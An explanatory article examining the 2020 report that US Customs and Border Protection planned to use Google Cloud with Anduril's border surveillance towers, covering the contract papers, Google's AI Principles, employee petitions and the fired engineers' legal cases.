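# Google Cloud, Anduril and the US border "virtual wall" contract revealed in October 2020

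## The border towers, Google Cloud and the Project Maven protests

On 21 October 2020 the US news site The Intercept reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) planned to use Google Cloud for a team testing surveillance towers on the border with Mexico. The contract papers listed a camera from Anduril Industries, the defence start-up that supplies the towers, among the projects for which CBP would use Google's technology. Google declined to discuss the contract with the site and later denied that its products were being tested for that purpose. The report mattered because Google had published a set of AI Principles for its work in 2018, after staff protested against a military contract known as Project Maven, and had also told staff that it was not involved in enforcement at the southern border.

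CBP, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has an Innovation Team, INVNT, that tests new commercial technology. The Anduril towers were one of the team's projects. Both supporters and critics use the term "virtual wall" for a network of towers, cameras, sensors and drones that detects people crossing the border without physically blocking them. Boeing won the contract for an earlier version, SBInet, under President George W. Bush, and that project ended in cost overruns and technical failures.

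### How an Anduril tower works

CBP calls the Anduril product an Autonomous Surveillance Tower. It is autonomous in that software examines what the tower's radar and day-and-night cameras pick up, and alerts a person only when it finds something of interest. On one of the agency's older systems, staff in a central room monitor the camera images.

That software is Lattice, which combines images with other sensor data. In written answers that the campaign group Privacy International published online, Anduril (2019) described how it then worked at the border. The sensors collected radar data and images, but no sound. Lattice used computer vision to label each detection as a person, a vehicle, a drone or something similar. It then sent an alert to an operator, usually with a few still images. The operator could dismiss the alert or open the image feed and decide whether to respond.

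CBP's own accounts match this. In a privacy analysis that EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) quoted in April 2026, the agency wrote that the system can tell a human from an animal or a vehicle without an operator's help, and that each alert includes a location and images. Chad Wolf, then acting head of DHS, told a congressional subcommittee in February 2020 that tower data would go in real time to CBP's Air and Marine Operations Center and to local Border Patrol stations, according to the trade publication GCN (2020). Staff there would assess the threat and organise the response.

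Accounts of the hardware differ. The Intercept described cameras, radar antennae, lasers and other sensors on an 80-foot pole. HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers*, an entry in a federal purchasing database, gives a height of 33 feet and lists radar, day and night cameras and onboard AI, but no lasers. The lower figure is very probably right for 2020. Shephard Media's *New Anduril extended range sensor deployed at US–Mexican border* also gives the standard tower's height as 10 metres, and Anduril unveiled an 80-foot model only in May 2024, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Debuts Latest Autonomous Surveillance Tower System* (2024). The lasers are harder to rule out, because CBP blacked out many technical details when it released the tower contract.

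The standard tower has a range of 1.5 miles for people and more than 2.5 miles for vehicles, according to CBP's fiscal 2022 budget papers, *Procurement, Construction, and Improvements* (2021). The towers run on renewable power, so they can stand in places without mains electricity, and they send their data over radio and commercial mobile networks. Agents can take one down and set it up elsewhere within two hours.

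Anduril also wrote that Lattice did not identify individuals or use facial recognition, that the border system kept images for no more than 30 days, and that its sensors typically left roads and towns out of their scans. However, CBP's *Statement of Work (SOW) for the Autonomous Surveillance Towers (AST) Systems*, the part of Anduril's contract that describes the purchase, lets the company train AI on images from the towers if it blurs faces before people label the images. Anduril may keep the labelled images until the contract ends, unless CBP directs otherwise, and the agency's later privacy analysis states that training records "should not be deleted".

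An operator can change the setting that excludes towns. When CBP sought a tower site in San Clemente, California, the city proposed a lease that would ban surveillance of neighbourhoods. CBP refused, EFF reported. The agency offered to configure the tower to avoid homes but still wanted to be able to follow smugglers who came ashore and passed through residential streets.

### The size and record of the programme

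In July 2020 CBP declared the towers a "program of record", which Defense Daily explained meant that they had moved from a research and development effort to a line item in the budget. CBP then had 60 towers and planned to buy 140 more. In a statement for Nextgov/FCW's *CBP taps Anduril for virtual border sentinel system* (2020), the agency said it had tested the first four in the San Diego area in early 2018, but the tower contract dates the San Diego pilot to February 2019. A spokesperson said the new towers would supplement, not replace, the agency's older towers and the physical wall.

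The project was reportedly worth $250 million to Anduril. That figure is the value of the whole award, not the amount already spent. The Intercept found records of a $35 million payment in September 2020. According to CBP's budget papers, the agency expanded the programme by buying 110 towers with 2020 funds, after moving in $37.9 million from two other camera systems. It planned to buy 30 more with a further $28 million in 2021, at about $930,000 each.

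There is much less evidence of what the towers achieve than of what they cost. The best-known early figures come from a 2018 Wired profile of Anduril, which The Intercept cited. At one test site, the system helped agents catch 55 people and seize 982 pounds of marijuana in ten weeks. Drugs were not involved in 39 of the 55 cases, and the article suggested that these people were simply looking for a better life. The figures cover a single site over a short period and include no estimate of how many people agents would have caught there without the system.

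The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) that the existing towers met all three of their key performance requirements, which cover detection, availability and data transmission. A tower could meet all three and have no effect on how many people cross the border. EFF is more critical and argues that more than 20 years of government reports have shown tower systems to be ineffective and wasteful.

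The programme has nonetheless grown to many times the size planned in 2020. GAO gives the number of towers of all makes as both 803 and 830, and CBP intends to have about 2,300 by March 2034. A CBP spending plan (2026) sets aside $1.297 billion for the towers. Anduril's share includes more than 350 standard towers and an order for over 200 of the taller model, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*.

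### Cloud computing and resellers

Cloud computing customers run programs and store data on rented machines in a provider's data centres, which they reach over a network. They generally pay according to use. Google's version, Google Cloud Platform, also offers AI tools. Some are ready-made, such as Vision AI, which detects and categorises people and objects in photographs and videos. Others let customers train their own models by running a large set of examples through an algorithm until it can make useful predictions about similar data.

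An agency could use a general service of this kind to translate documents or to analyse camera images, and the purchase alone would not be evidence of either. A record of a cloud sale is therefore weaker evidence of a particular use than, say, a record of a radar sale.

It is also unclear what a border tower would need from Google. CBP's programme description places AI on board the tower, so the tower could first detect a person without using a data centre. Cloud computing is more likely to be used for training the image models, storing pictures and combining data from many towers. The tower contract offers some support for this reading. CBP listed cloud software among the items that Anduril must hand over when the contract ends, and its rules on labelling images allow temporary storage on AWS, Amazon's competitor to Google Cloud.

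Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher who had helped to organise the Maven protests, told The Intercept that smaller companies license computing power from the tech giants, and that without this infrastructure Anduril and the data company Palantir "couldn't operate as they do now". This is plausible for the industry in general, because training image recognition from scratch takes a great deal of data, money and processing power, but it is not evidence that the towers depended on Google in particular. CBP had been running Anduril towers for eighteen months when it accepted the Google Cloud proposal in August 2020, counting from the later of the two dates for the San Diego pilot.

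CBP bought from Google through Thundercat Technology, a reseller in Virginia. A reseller buys a technology company's products and sells them to a government agency under its own contract, which spares the technology company much of the work of dealing with federal purchasing rules. The practice is common and does not prove that anyone wanted to hide a sale. But it makes sales harder to trace, because the agency's contract names the reseller and a search for Google among the agency's suppliers can miss the sale. Tech Inquiry brought the Thundercat papers to light through a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to government records. The former Google scientist Jack Poulson founded the research group after leaving the company over ethical concerns.

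### Project Maven

Google's employees had already seen the company do government work through an intermediary. Project Maven was a Pentagon effort to use AI to recognise objects in drone images. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal, which kept Google's role out of view.

When Google employees learned of Project Maven in 2018, they protested, fearing that their technology would contribute to killing. Some signed a letter of protest. According to The Intercept, they also objected to deceptive claims Google had made about the project and to its attempts to keep the military work secret. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published its AI Principles in June 2018.

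Anduril took the opposite course and quietly won a Maven contract of its own. At the same time, its founder, Palmer Luckey, who had earlier created the virtual-reality company Oculus VR, repeatedly attacked Google for abandoning the Pentagon and blamed the decision on "a fringe inside of their own company".

The CBP purchase resembled the Project Maven work that had drawn protests in 2018. In both cases, Google supplied the government through a contractor, and the customer wanted to pick people out in surveillance images. But Google's work on Maven was entirely for image recognition, while CBP ordered a general cloud service and named the Anduril camera as one of several possible uses.

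## What the CBP contract papers show

The evidence linking Anduril's camera to the Google purchase comes from a small set of papers that CBP released in response to a FOIA request from Tech Inquiry. According to The Intercept, CBP accepted a proposal in August 2020 to use Google Cloud for INVNT's work, with Thundercat as the reseller. A statement of work describes why INVNT wanted the service. The Intercept quoted two sentences from it and described some of the product features it lists. The article doesn't give the purchase price, which would have helped show whether this was a small trial or a system built to process images from 60 towers.

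The papers appear to be genuine. When asked about a spelling mistake in the statement of work, CBP answered without disowning the document. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, referred to its "lengthy list of programs the agency may be testing" while denying any part in border enforcement, according to a CNBC report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian tells employees it isn't helping with virtual border wall*.

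### The orders and their dates

CBP was buying Google Cloud through Thundercat well before August 2020. MuckRock's *CBP Google Cloud Contract 2019* (2020) is the record of a FOIA request that a user of MuckRock, a website for filing and sharing such requests, submitted on 12 June 2020. The user asked for CBP's contract with Thundercat for "Google Cloud licenses", which started on 13 May 2019, and gave its order number. CBP granted the request in part and said it would send some of the records only to the requester. The record does not link the request to Tech Inquiry.

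It is unclear which order the statement of work belongs to. The Intercept presented it with the August 2020 award and mentioned no other Google order. But by one account it came from an earlier agreement, and the May 2019 order is an obvious candidate.

The document's content fits 2019 slightly better. In a presentation that year, INVNT's deputy director, Chris Pietrzak, listed "Anduril towers" among the technologies the team was testing. By August 2020 CBP had made the towers a program of record, so an Anduril camera would have been a less natural example of an "innovation project". This is weak evidence, though, because CBP's contract for the towers shows that INVNT was still setting requirements for more of them after the San Diego pilot, and the team could have kept experimenting with the cameras.

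An order number on the statement of work would probably settle the date, because CBP's order numbers include the year. The May 2019 order's number contains "19", and a September 2020 order's number contains "20". Without an order number on the statement, the record supports either date.

The date of the statement of work affects how much the lack of any evidence of use means. If the statement belongs to the August 2020 award, CBP had had about two months to act on it when The Intercept published its article, and few projects would have left much of a trace by then. If it belongs to the May 2019 order, CBP had had 17 months, and the lack of any reported test would mean somewhat more.

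CBP was also getting Google products in other ways. In August 2019 it began a free trial of Anthos, Google's software for running programs across several clouds, according to Business Insider. MuckRock's *Google Cloud contract CBP 2020* (2020) records a request for an order that began on 30 September 2020, in which CBP bought "Google/Quantexa software" through a different reseller, Four Points Technology. Quantexa is a data analytics company. A record of a Google sale to CBP therefore does not necessarily concern INVNT, let alone the towers.

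### The sentence that names Anduril

The key sentence in the statement of work begins by stating that Google Cloud "will be utilized for doing innovation projects" for INVNT. It then gives four examples:

- "next generation IoT", or internet of things, which means sensors and other devices connected to a network;
- natural language processing, which means software that analyses text or speech;
- language translation;
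- "Andril [sic] image camera".

The sentence ends with "any other future looking project for CBP". The misspelling left some doubt about which company it referred to until CBP confirmed to The Intercept that it was Anduril.

This is a loose plan. The word "like" introduces the four items as examples, and the closing phrase would cover almost anything the agency wanted to try. CBP could have used Google Cloud only for translation and still followed the plan.

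But the camera is the only example in the list that is a named supplier's product. The others are broad fields or tasks. An official who only wanted to cover every possible use could have written "image analysis". The phrase "Andril image camera" suggests that whoever drafted the sentence had a particular project in mind, and it is the best evidence in the papers that CBP meant to use Google Cloud with Anduril's equipment.

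The phrase "next generation IoT" does not specify what the project was or mention a tower. CBP's tower contract describes a family of systems that may include sensors on vehicles and small drones as well as on towers, and the agency seems to have bought Anduril drones by then. Chavez (2019), in *Anduril's New Border Surveillance Contract With the US Marine Corps & CBP*, published a $203,000 CBP contract for a "small unmanned aerial system" that the campaign group Mijente understood to be for Anduril's Ghost drones. A tower camera is still the most likely reading, given that INVNT was testing the towers and that "next generation IoT" could cover them as networked sensors.

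The statement of work next gives Google's "unique product features" as the reason for choosing it, which reads like a justification for buying one brand rather than another. The features include machine learning tools such as AI Platform, which lets customers train models on their own data. That is relevant to a camera, but customers could equally train a model on text, and two of the four examples listed concern language.

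The Intercept's information about Vision AI, Google's ready-made image recognition service, came from Google's advertising, and it did not report that the statement of work mentions the service. Such a mention would be much stronger evidence of a plan to analyse border images.

### Where Google Cloud could have handled a tower image

Suppose an Anduril tower photographs a person walking near the border at night. Lattice classifies the figure as human and alerts an operator. The system has now done its main job without Google, but Google Cloud could still be used in three places.

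**Storage.** The tower system saves the image as part of an event with its own identifier, so that staff can replay it later, according to the CBP privacy analysis that EFF quoted. CBP could keep an archive of these events on Google's servers. The tower contract would make this easy, because it requires Anduril to hand over operational data according to CBP's instructions, including where to store it. Google would then hold the image, but no Google software would need to examine it.

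The tower contract lets Anduril train its recognition algorithms on tower images. The company must blur faces and, before people label an image, remove all the accompanying data except a time-stamp and a sensor identifier. It must also remove anything that would identify the image as CBP's.

The contract gives the training itself to Anduril, and the only cloud company named in its released text is Amazon. Google could still supply the computing power, but CBP's own Google Cloud account would be used only if the agency gave Anduril access to it, or if INVNT copied the images and trained its own model. An INVNT experiment of this kind would fit the statement of work well, since AI Platform is a tool for training models.

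**Google's own image recognition.** CBP could send the picture to Vision AI and receive a list of what it contains, such as a person or a vehicle. This is the only one of the three uses in which a Google model would identify what was in the camera's pictures. CBP's need for it was also the least obvious, because, as The Intercept noted, the version of Lattice shown to Wired in 2018 already appeared to do something similar. INVNT might still have wanted to compare the two systems or search old images.

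The Google papers do not specify any of these uses. The Intercept acknowledged that they do not explain how Google's object recognition would work with Anduril's technology.

Other records could narrow the possibilities. The tower contract requires Anduril to give CBP a description of the system's hardware, software and network, and to get approval before changing the software. If Google Cloud had become part of the working system, those documents should mention it. An INVNT experiment on copied images would probably not appear in them, so the lack of any mention would not rule one out.

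Contract papers for a later project near Tucson are far more specific than the ones from 2020. They include a diagram of video data passing through CBP's Google Cloud system, according to The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025).

### The headline and the evidence

The claims that people have drawn from the 2020 papers differ a good deal in how well the papers support them.

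| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CBP bought Google Cloud through Thundercat | Shown | The August 2020 award; an order for licences that began in May 2019 |
| CBP listed an Anduril camera as a use for Google Cloud | Shown | The statement of work, and CBP's confirmation of the name |
| Google's image recognition would serve the towers | Inferred | INVNT was testing the towers, and Google's AI tools were among the reasons for the purchase |
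| An image from a tower reached Google's servers | Not shown | The papers describe a plan and record no test or transfer |
| Google and Anduril had a contract with each other | Not shown | CBP was the customer for both companies' products |

CBP seems to have bought the two companies' products separately. Chavez also published a $4.8 million CBP contract for "border surveillance equipment", apparently ten Anduril towers, which the agency bought in 2018 through the reseller Govplace. The contract does not name Anduril, but Mijente attributed it to the company because CBP had released it in response to a request for contracts for Anduril products. Resellers and redactions could hide a link between Google and Anduril, though CBP could use their products together without such a link.

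The article, by Fang and Biddle (2020), ran under the headline *Google AI Tech Will Be Used for Virtual Border Wall, CBP Contract Shows*. "Will be used" is close to the wording of the statement of work and fairly describes what CBP planned. The rest of the headline goes further than the papers do. It describes a general cloud service as "AI tech" and a camera as the virtual wall, and "shows" presents a reasonable inference as established fact. The body of the article is more careful and states that it was unclear how CBP planned to use Google Cloud with Anduril.

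The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Contracts suggest Google AI technology may be used for virtual border wall* (2020) reflects the strength of the evidence more accurately. The centre, which tracks allegations against companies, changed "will" to "may" and "shows" to "suggest" in the title.

Two critics quoted by The Intercept also went beyond the papers. Meredith Whittaker gave "Anduril with Google" as an example of a start-up licensing computing power, but in these papers the licensee is CBP. Jack Poulson argued that Google was "comfortable with Anduril and CBP surveilling migrants through their Cloud AI", which assumes that Cloud AI was used this way and that Google knew. Neither critic offered separate evidence in the article.

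Later accounts have made the claim stronger without adding evidence. In its 2025 article, The Intercept wrote that the 2020 document said Google Cloud would be used with Anduril's towers, but the sentence it quoted mentions only a camera. *Anduril Industries Inc* (2023), an entry in the company database of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, goes further, stating as fact that the towers CBP has received since 2020 use "Google technologies" to monitor the border. The 2020 papers show only that CBP planned to use Google Cloud with an Anduril camera.

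## What Google told its staff, and how staff responded

The main evidence that CBP did not carry out its plan for the Anduril camera is what Google told its employees. Google began making these statements in 2019, when CBP was considering moving more of its computing to the cloud and some Google staff wanted the company not to take part.

### The assurances of 2019

The broadest assurance is also the least well documented. According to a later lawsuit, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in 2019 that Google would not join any project "associated with the southern border". A lawsuit is a weaker source for exact words than a transcript, because people suing a company have reason to quote its promises as broadly as possible. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out translation software for officers at a border crossing as well as cameras for detecting people in the desert, but not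 work for CBP at an airport.

Kurian's comments on the Anthos trial are better documented. Business Insider reported that CBP's free trial began on 9 August 2019 through a reseller. Google had released Anthos only in April and did not yet let resellers offer free trials. A Google employee who had seen the contracts told the site that an executive on the cloud team "pushed through an exception" for CBP. Google declined to comment, so that employee is the only source for the exception.

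Kurian acknowledged the trial in an email to a mailing list open to all of Google's engineers. He wrote that CBP would use the trial for "IT services" and that Google had not yet made a paid deal with the agency for this project. Two employees who read the email saw it as an attempt to calm people down and thought "IT services" played down the possibility that CBP would use the product for more controversial work, such as deportations.

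They had a point that "IT services" could describe almost any use of Anthos, which runs whatever software a customer chooses. The remark about payment also covered only one project. CBP's order for Google Cloud licences had started three months earlier, on 13 May, according to the records request on MuckRock. In July the agency disclosed that it already used cloud services from Google and four other companies. Kurian's statement could be accurate and still give an engineer the impression that Google was not yet selling to CBP at all.

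### The August 2019 petition

CBP made that disclosure in a request for information, which agencies use to sound out suppliers before formal bidding. On 14 August a group called Googlers for Human Rights responded with a public petition asking Google to promise not to bid for the expected contract. Its main demand, quoted in *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies* (De Vynck, 2019), was much broader. It wanted Google to commit publicly not to support CBP, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Office of Refugee Resettlement "with any infrastructure, funding, or engineering resources, directly or indirectly", until they stopped abusing human rights. ICE arrests and deports people inside the country, and the Office of Refugee Resettlement looks after refugees and migrant children who arrive alone.

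CBP bought Google's products through resellers, so the words "directly or indirectly" would cover the Thundercat orders and the Anthos trial. "Any infrastructure" would also cover translation and office software. Kurian's assurances were about kinds of project, while the petition was about the customer, so Google could have kept every assurance and still done what the signatories objected to.

The petition also cited Google's AI Principles, according to Latinovations (2019), particularly the pledge not to build technology for purposes that conflict with international law and human rights. The organisers wrote in a post, quoted in Truthdig's *Google Employees Protest Proposed Contract With ICE, CBP*, that the winning bidder would be "streamlining CBP's infrastructure and facilitating its human rights abuses". On that view, even ordinary computing for the agency was objectionable, whether or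 not the software ever examined an image from the border.

De Vynck reported 70 signatures on the day the petition came out, but the total reached about 600 that day. It had passed 800 by Friday morning, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Employees urge Google not to work with U.S. immigration agencies*. The Migration Policy Institute's *Cubicle Activism* gives a total of 1,495 signatures, compared with more than 4,000 for the petition over Project Maven.

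The Anthos trial began five days before the petition appeared, so whoever approved the exception was not overriding the petition, although Business Insider wrote that executives had pushed the trial through "amid employee protests".

Google did not respond to the Associated Press. CBP's acting commissioner, Mark Morgan, called the petition's rhetoric "absolutely irresponsible" and "misinformed". Staff protests over immigration work rarely succeeded. The Migration Policy Institute counted only three companies where they had: McKinsey, Edelman and Chef.

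In June 2020, employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to stop selling technology to the police. The company answered that its general cloud platforms would remain available to governments and police forces, according to Fortune's *Google workers ask CEO to end police work* (2020). That position was hard to reconcile with the kind of customer ban the 2019 petition wanted. Two months later, CBP accepted the proposal to use Google Cloud for INVNT.

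### The firings and the legal cases

On 25 November 2019 Google fired four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reports that Google told staff the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. A spokeswoman said they had systematically accessed and passed on other employees' materials, and that Google had dismissed nobody for raising concerns. The engineers disputed this and said Google had fired them for organising against its work with CBP and for other workplace advocacy.

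The two accounts differ more over why Google punished the engineers than over what the engineers did. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had found internal documents indicating that Google intended to contract with the border agency, according to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*. Berland later testified that he had signed up for updates to certain colleagues' calendars to find out what role an anti-union consultancy was playing at the company. Duke argued that the case depended on whether Google enforced its policy arbitrarily or against people engaged in protected organising.

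Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, soon afterwards. She had written a pop-up message reminding colleagues of their right to organise. BTPM (2020) reported that Google said she had abused her access to internal tools.

The workers took their complaints to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right of private-sector employees to act together over their working conditions. They filed the first on 3 December 2019, according to the docket in the NLRB's *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019). A year later the agency issued a formal complaint against Google, but only over Berland and Spiers. It initially dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman, the three who had organised against the CBP work. According to Vice, the agency reversed that decision on appeal after President Joe Biden replaced its general counsel.

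Berland settled first, in a private agreement that the NLRB approved in July 2021, according to agency records cited in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021). Neither side disclosed the terms, and Google denied wrongdoing. The trial over the remaining claims opened in August. In November, Duke, Rivers and Waldman also sued Google in a California court for breach of contract. They argued that the company had violated the line "Don't be evil" in its code of conduct by firing them after they organised against the CBP work.

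All of these cases ended in March 2022 without a ruling on the firings. By then, disputes over Google's internal documents and over whether its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had to testify had halted the trial. Google settled with six current and former employees on undisclosed terms. O'Brien (2022) reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* that the six were Duke, Rivers, Waldman, Spiers and two others whom, according to their lawyer, Google had coercively questioned and unlawfully disciplined. None of the fired workers got their jobs back. The three engineers withdrew the "Don't be evil" lawsuit on 17 March, and the NLRB docket shows a judge's order two days later. Dave and Love of Reuters reported that the judge had dismissed the case.

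The settlement left open whether US labour law protects employees who protest against their employer's choice of customers. Google's lawyer had told the NLRB that it does not. The cases also produced little public evidence about the border. The documents the judge ordered Google to hand over concerned Project Vivian, its campaign against unionisation, and the settlement kept them private. The papers the engineers had found indicated an intention to sell to CBP, which fits with the licence order and the Anthos trial but has no particular connection with Anduril or the towers.

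### Kurian's denial in October 2020

After The Intercept's article appeared, employees raised the subject again at a staff meeting on Friday 30 October, asking Kurian about the report that Google's AI might be used with Anduril's technology. He replied that Google, as it had said before, was not working on "any projects associated with immigration enforcement at the southern border". He acknowledged the long list of programmes in the statement of work, but said Google had spoken directly to CBP, which had confirmed that it was "not testing our products for those purposes".

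Kurian almost certainly used these words. They come from a participant's transcript, which Google told CNBC was accurate, according to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is less clear what the words rule out.

The denial is narrower than the 2019 assurance in the lawsuit. A promise to avoid any project "associated with the southern border" would cover an INVNT experiment with a border camera, whatever its purpose. The 2020 version covers only immigration enforcement there, and CBP might not have classed an early camera experiment as enforcement. But Kurian presented his answer as repeating what Google had said before, and the two phrases differ only in the words "immigration enforcement at". The lawsuit may contain a shortened version of what he said in 2019, in which case Google's position had not changed.

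Kurian also used the present tense when he said that CBP was not testing the products, so CBP could still have planned to test them later or have dropped an earlier plan to do so.

"Those purposes" could mean immigration enforcement or everything listed in the statement of work. The list includes translation, and Google told The Intercept in 2025 that CBP had used Google Cloud for "work like translation". Google gave no date, so CBP may not have been doing this in 2020, but the statement makes it less likely that Kurian meant to deny the whole list. The narrower reading also fits the preceding sentence in his answer, which was about immigration enforcement. If he meant only enforcement, he was not denying that CBP used Google Cloud, and his answer covers the camera only if testing it counted as enforcement.

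It is also unclear what would count as Google "working on" a project. If CBP rented Google's servers and ran an experiment with its own staff or another contractor, Google might truthfully say that it was not working on the project. CBP's confirmation helps here because it concerned how the agency was using the products, not what Google's engineers were doing.

Mijente, the group that had published Anduril's earlier border contracts, did not accept that confirmation as sufficient. "We simply cannot take CBP's word for it," its senior campaign director, Jacinta Gonzalez, said in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google defends CBP work after employees question contract*. She thought employees who accepted the agency's word as evidence would give Google an excuse not to investigate fully.

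Gonzalez was right that this was weak evidence. It reached staff second-hand, and CBP had an interest in keeping a supplier whose employees wanted it to leave. But CBP was best placed to know what its own team was testing, and there is no evidence that it misled Google. Google could probably have checked part of the answer itself, because its billing records should show whether an account has used an image recognition service, even if nobody at Google looks at the images. Kurian did not mention such a check in his reported remarks.

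Google also replied in writing to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which had asked the companies involved to respond. The centre lists the reply, dated 11 November, as *Google response to concerns about the use of Google Cloud technology* (2020). Thundercat and Anduril did not respond. In its summary of the dispute five days later, the centre wrote that, according to Kurian, CBP had confirmed that Google's technology "won't be used" for a virtual wall or any other immigration enforcement at the border. This is a stronger claim than what Kurian said in the transcript, where he made no promise about future use and did not mention the virtual wall by name.

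The Intercept overstated the matter in the other direction when it wrote in 2025 that Kurian had been "directly contradicting" DHS. The statement of work set out a plan, and CBP had confirmed only that "Andril" meant Anduril. Neither established that a test was under way. Kurian's denial would contradict them only if CBP had already acted on the plan by the end of October 2020, which the papers do not show. The Intercept acknowledged in the same article that the denial might have been true when he made it.

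### The February 2026 petition

Google staff petitioned the company again on 6 February 2026, after a series of operations by federal immigration agents in Minneapolis that were linked to fatal shootings. More than 900 employees had signed by that evening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026), and the total later passed 1,100. HCAMag's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company's links to ICE* reported their claims that Google Cloud was helping to connect CBP's surveillance systems along the border and was supporting ImmigrationOS, a Palantir platform. The signatories also objected that Google had blocked apps for tracking ICE while YouTube ran advertisements urging migrants to "self-deport".

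Signatories of both petitions asked Google to stop working with CBP and ICE. The 2019 signatories asked for a public promise covering all support, and set a condition under which work could resume. In 2026 the signatories asked Google to disclose all its contracts with immigration agencies, withdraw from them, and set "red lines" for the use of its cloud and AI by any state security body. The emphasis on disclosure is understandable, because employees had learned of the INVNT purchase from the press, not from Google, and a promise about indirect support is of little use to staff who cannot find out what resellers have sold.

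The 2026 petition also asked for an emergency staff meeting, recorded and without filtered questions, and for more flexible home working and legal and immigration support for workers at risk. An employment lawyer told HR Brew (*Google employees signed a petition opposing the company's ties to ICE*, 2026) that federal labour law protects petitions about wages, safety or working conditions, but that no real law protects employees who complain about an employer's lawful business. He put this petition in the unprotected group, though its requests about the employees' own situation may have a better chance of legal protection than the rest. The requests about safety give the signatories an argument that the engineers fired in 2019 could not make as easily about a cloud contract.

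Google declined to comment to Bloomberg on the petition. HCAMag reported that Google had earlier said some of its work with DHS involved basic cloud infrastructure available to many customers. Asked in 2025 about CBP's project to add AI to older towers near Tucson, a Google executive similarly told The Intercept that customers could buy the company's standard computing and storage products for their own use. Kurian had told staff in 2020 that CBP was not testing Google's products for border enforcement. The later answers describe what Google sells and do not repeat that denial.

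## Whether the sale broke Google's commitments

Kurian denied that CBP was testing Google's products at the border. Whether such a test would have broken a commitment is a separate question that depends mainly on the AI Principles, which Google published and applied to all its AI work.

### The wording of the 2018 AI Principles

Google began with seven objectives for its AI, such as being socially beneficial and being accountable to people. It then listed four kinds of application for which it would "not design or deploy AI":

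- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- "technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The list does not mention borders or immigration. Google refused only surveillance that violated international norms, which it did not name. Fortune (2018) pointed this out when the principles appeared, adding that the United States was then rewriting many of those norms. The promise about overall harm also left room for judgement, because Google would still go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

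Google came closest to naming its norms two years later. According to its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), Google's reviewers drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Freedom House's annual report on political freedom and Transparency International's corruption index. The Universal Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy and gives them a right to seek asylum, but it does not forbid states from monitoring their borders.

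In the last of the seven objectives, Google promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". It also promised to evaluate the likely uses of its technology, considering the technology's purpose, whether it was unique or widely available, the scale of its use, and whether Google was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions".

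This suggests that Google would hold itself less responsible for a standard product than for one it built for a customer. But the nature of its involvement was only one of several factors to weigh, and Google did not write that it could support a forbidden application if the tools were general-purpose.

### How Google reviewed cloud deals

Six months after publishing the principles, Google announced a formal review structure for "new projects, products and deals". One team made initial assessments, a group of senior experts advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. Google had already carried out more than 100 reviews and had held back a general-purpose facial recognition service.

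Google Cloud had its own review procedures. Tracy Frey, a director in the Cloud AI group, described them in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) on 1 September 2020, within weeks of CBP's decision to accept the Google Cloud proposal. She wrote that one review examined products and another examined early-stage deals in which Google would build custom AI for a client. Because Google had already reviewed its standard products, the deal reviews could concentrate on "unique and custom use cases".

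The CBP purchase probably would not have gone through this kind of deal review, because a reseller was supplying products that any customer could buy. Using them with a border camera might have counted as a unique use, but a reviewer would have had to know about the camera, and no public evidence shows that anyone at Google read the statement of work before the sale.

Two other safeguards could have caught the sale. According to the progress update, reviewers checked upcoming customer deals for heightened risk, and any employee could ask for a review. Most employees learned of the sale from the press, so the second safeguard was of little use.

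Google has not published a review of the CBP sale. Frey wrote that the company did not disclose every decision because doing so would conflict with its privacy commitments, and that she did not think it was necessary. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google reviewed and approved the sale or never reviewed it. Approval would show how Google interpreted its principles, while the lack of a review would suggest a gap in its procedure.

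### The case for a breach

Whittaker mainly criticized this procedure. She told The Intercept that the sale showed "just how insufficient this kind of corporate self-governance really is", and asked who made the decisions in a review process that was almost entirely hidden from workers and the public. Google's own descriptions of the review largely support her point about secrecy, but a secret review can still reach a decision that complies with the principles.

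She also argued that big technology companies were providing "core infrastructure for racist and harmful border regimes", and that this mattered whether or not the product carried Google's name. On this view, selling ordinary computing can be as serious as selling image recognition. That is a reasonable moral position, but Google had expressly said that the type of tool mattered.

Whittaker also objected that the principles allowed work with an agency engaged in abuses "including forced sterilization". She was probably referring to allegations a nurse made in September 2020 about gynaecological surgery at a detention centre in Georgia. That centre held people for ICE, not CBP, so the allegations are poor evidence about the agency that bought Google Cloud.

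Poulson accused Google of wanting the large profits from cloud services without "any accountability for the impacts". He offered no evidence of that motive in the article, but he did identify a weakness in the safeguards. A company that mainly reviews custom deals will learn little about what customers do with its standard products.

The employees who signed the 2019 petition made the broadest argument. They objected to any support for CBP or ICE because, they wrote, both agencies were "in grave violation of international human rights law". De Vynck noted at the time that CBP had separated children from their families and was detaining migrants indefinitely.

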